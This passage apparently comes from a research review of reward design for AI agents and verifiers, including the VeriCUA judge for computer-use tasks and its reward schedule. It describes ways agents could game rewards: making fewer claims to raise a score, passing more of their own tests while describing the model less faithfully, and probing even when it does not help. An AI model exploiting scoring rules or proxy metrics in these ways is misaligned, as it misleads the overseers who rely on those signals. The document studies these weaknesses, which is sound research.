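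The agent could make fewer claims. When the prompt explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, the agent made 18–35% fewer on four of the six datasets. But during the ordinary search, the feedback did not include the number of claims and each run had at most 38 proposals, so the agent had little chance to discover this way of gaming the reward. The search also changed only the agent's prompts, so the result gives little reassurance about reinforcement learning, which can reinforce an accidental success many times.

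A different problem appeared when the agent could test its claims before submitting them. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on data kept out of the search fell from 0.034 to 0.016. A designer who tracked only the share that passed would have seen an improvement, even though the claims described the model less faithfully. Lee and colleagues caution that their scoring rules for small models may explain part of the fall, and the experiment used one language model and three runs per condition.

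### Training the choice of checks

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a system to choose its checks and assessed how it used them. VeriCUA judges whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. A trained model, the judge, reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots. It can then give a verdict or ask a second model, the probe, to look for evidence in the open applications. Training changes only the judge, which receives these rewards:

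| Final verdict | Without a probe | After using the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The judge's expected reward is 1.7*p* − 0.7 if it answers at once and *q* − 0.3 if it probes first, where *p* is the probability that its verdict is right without a probe and *q* is the probability after one. Probing is therefore better when *q* is above 1.7*p* − 0.4. If *p* is 0.7, the probe has to raise the chance of a right verdict above 0.79.

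The schedule has two weaknesses. When *p* is below about 0.57, even a useless probe raises the expected reward, because probing reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict. In practice this affects only values from 0.5 to 0.57, since the better of two possible verdicts always has at least an even chance of being right. The reward also doesn't depend on how much the judge probes, so a second request carries no added penalty. A fixed limit of two rounds restricts this extra probing.

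VeriCUA, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge, matched the official outcome 74.1% of the time on average across three sets of desktop, mobile and web tasks. GPT-5.4, prompted with examples and using the same probe, matched it 68.7% of the time. VeriCUA also used 48–60% fewer probe tokens, so a reward for the amount of checking would have favoured the less accurate judge.

The researchers also examined 33 desktop cases in which the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence but the probe could still reach it.

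| Share of probe actions | GPT-5.4 | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at relevant evidence | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| Aimless scrolling or waiting | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Returning to something already inspected | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| Leading nowhere | 25.4% | 21.7% |

These measures assess the purpose of each check, which a count of probes cannot do, but they don't show how much the reward schedule contributed. On the desktop tasks, agreement rose from 73.7% to 79.4% when the judge imitated successful examples from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.0%. The reported comparisons do not include a reward for right verdicts alone, so we can't tell whether the lower reward for probing helped.

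The researchers used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train a computer-use agent. With four attempts per task, the agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks when the trained judge supplied the rewards and 45.7% when the untrained judge did, a difference of four tasks. The trained judge also requested probes less often during this training (4.3% of cases versus 5.7%) and wrongly failed fewer successful attempts (4.6% versus 10.0%).
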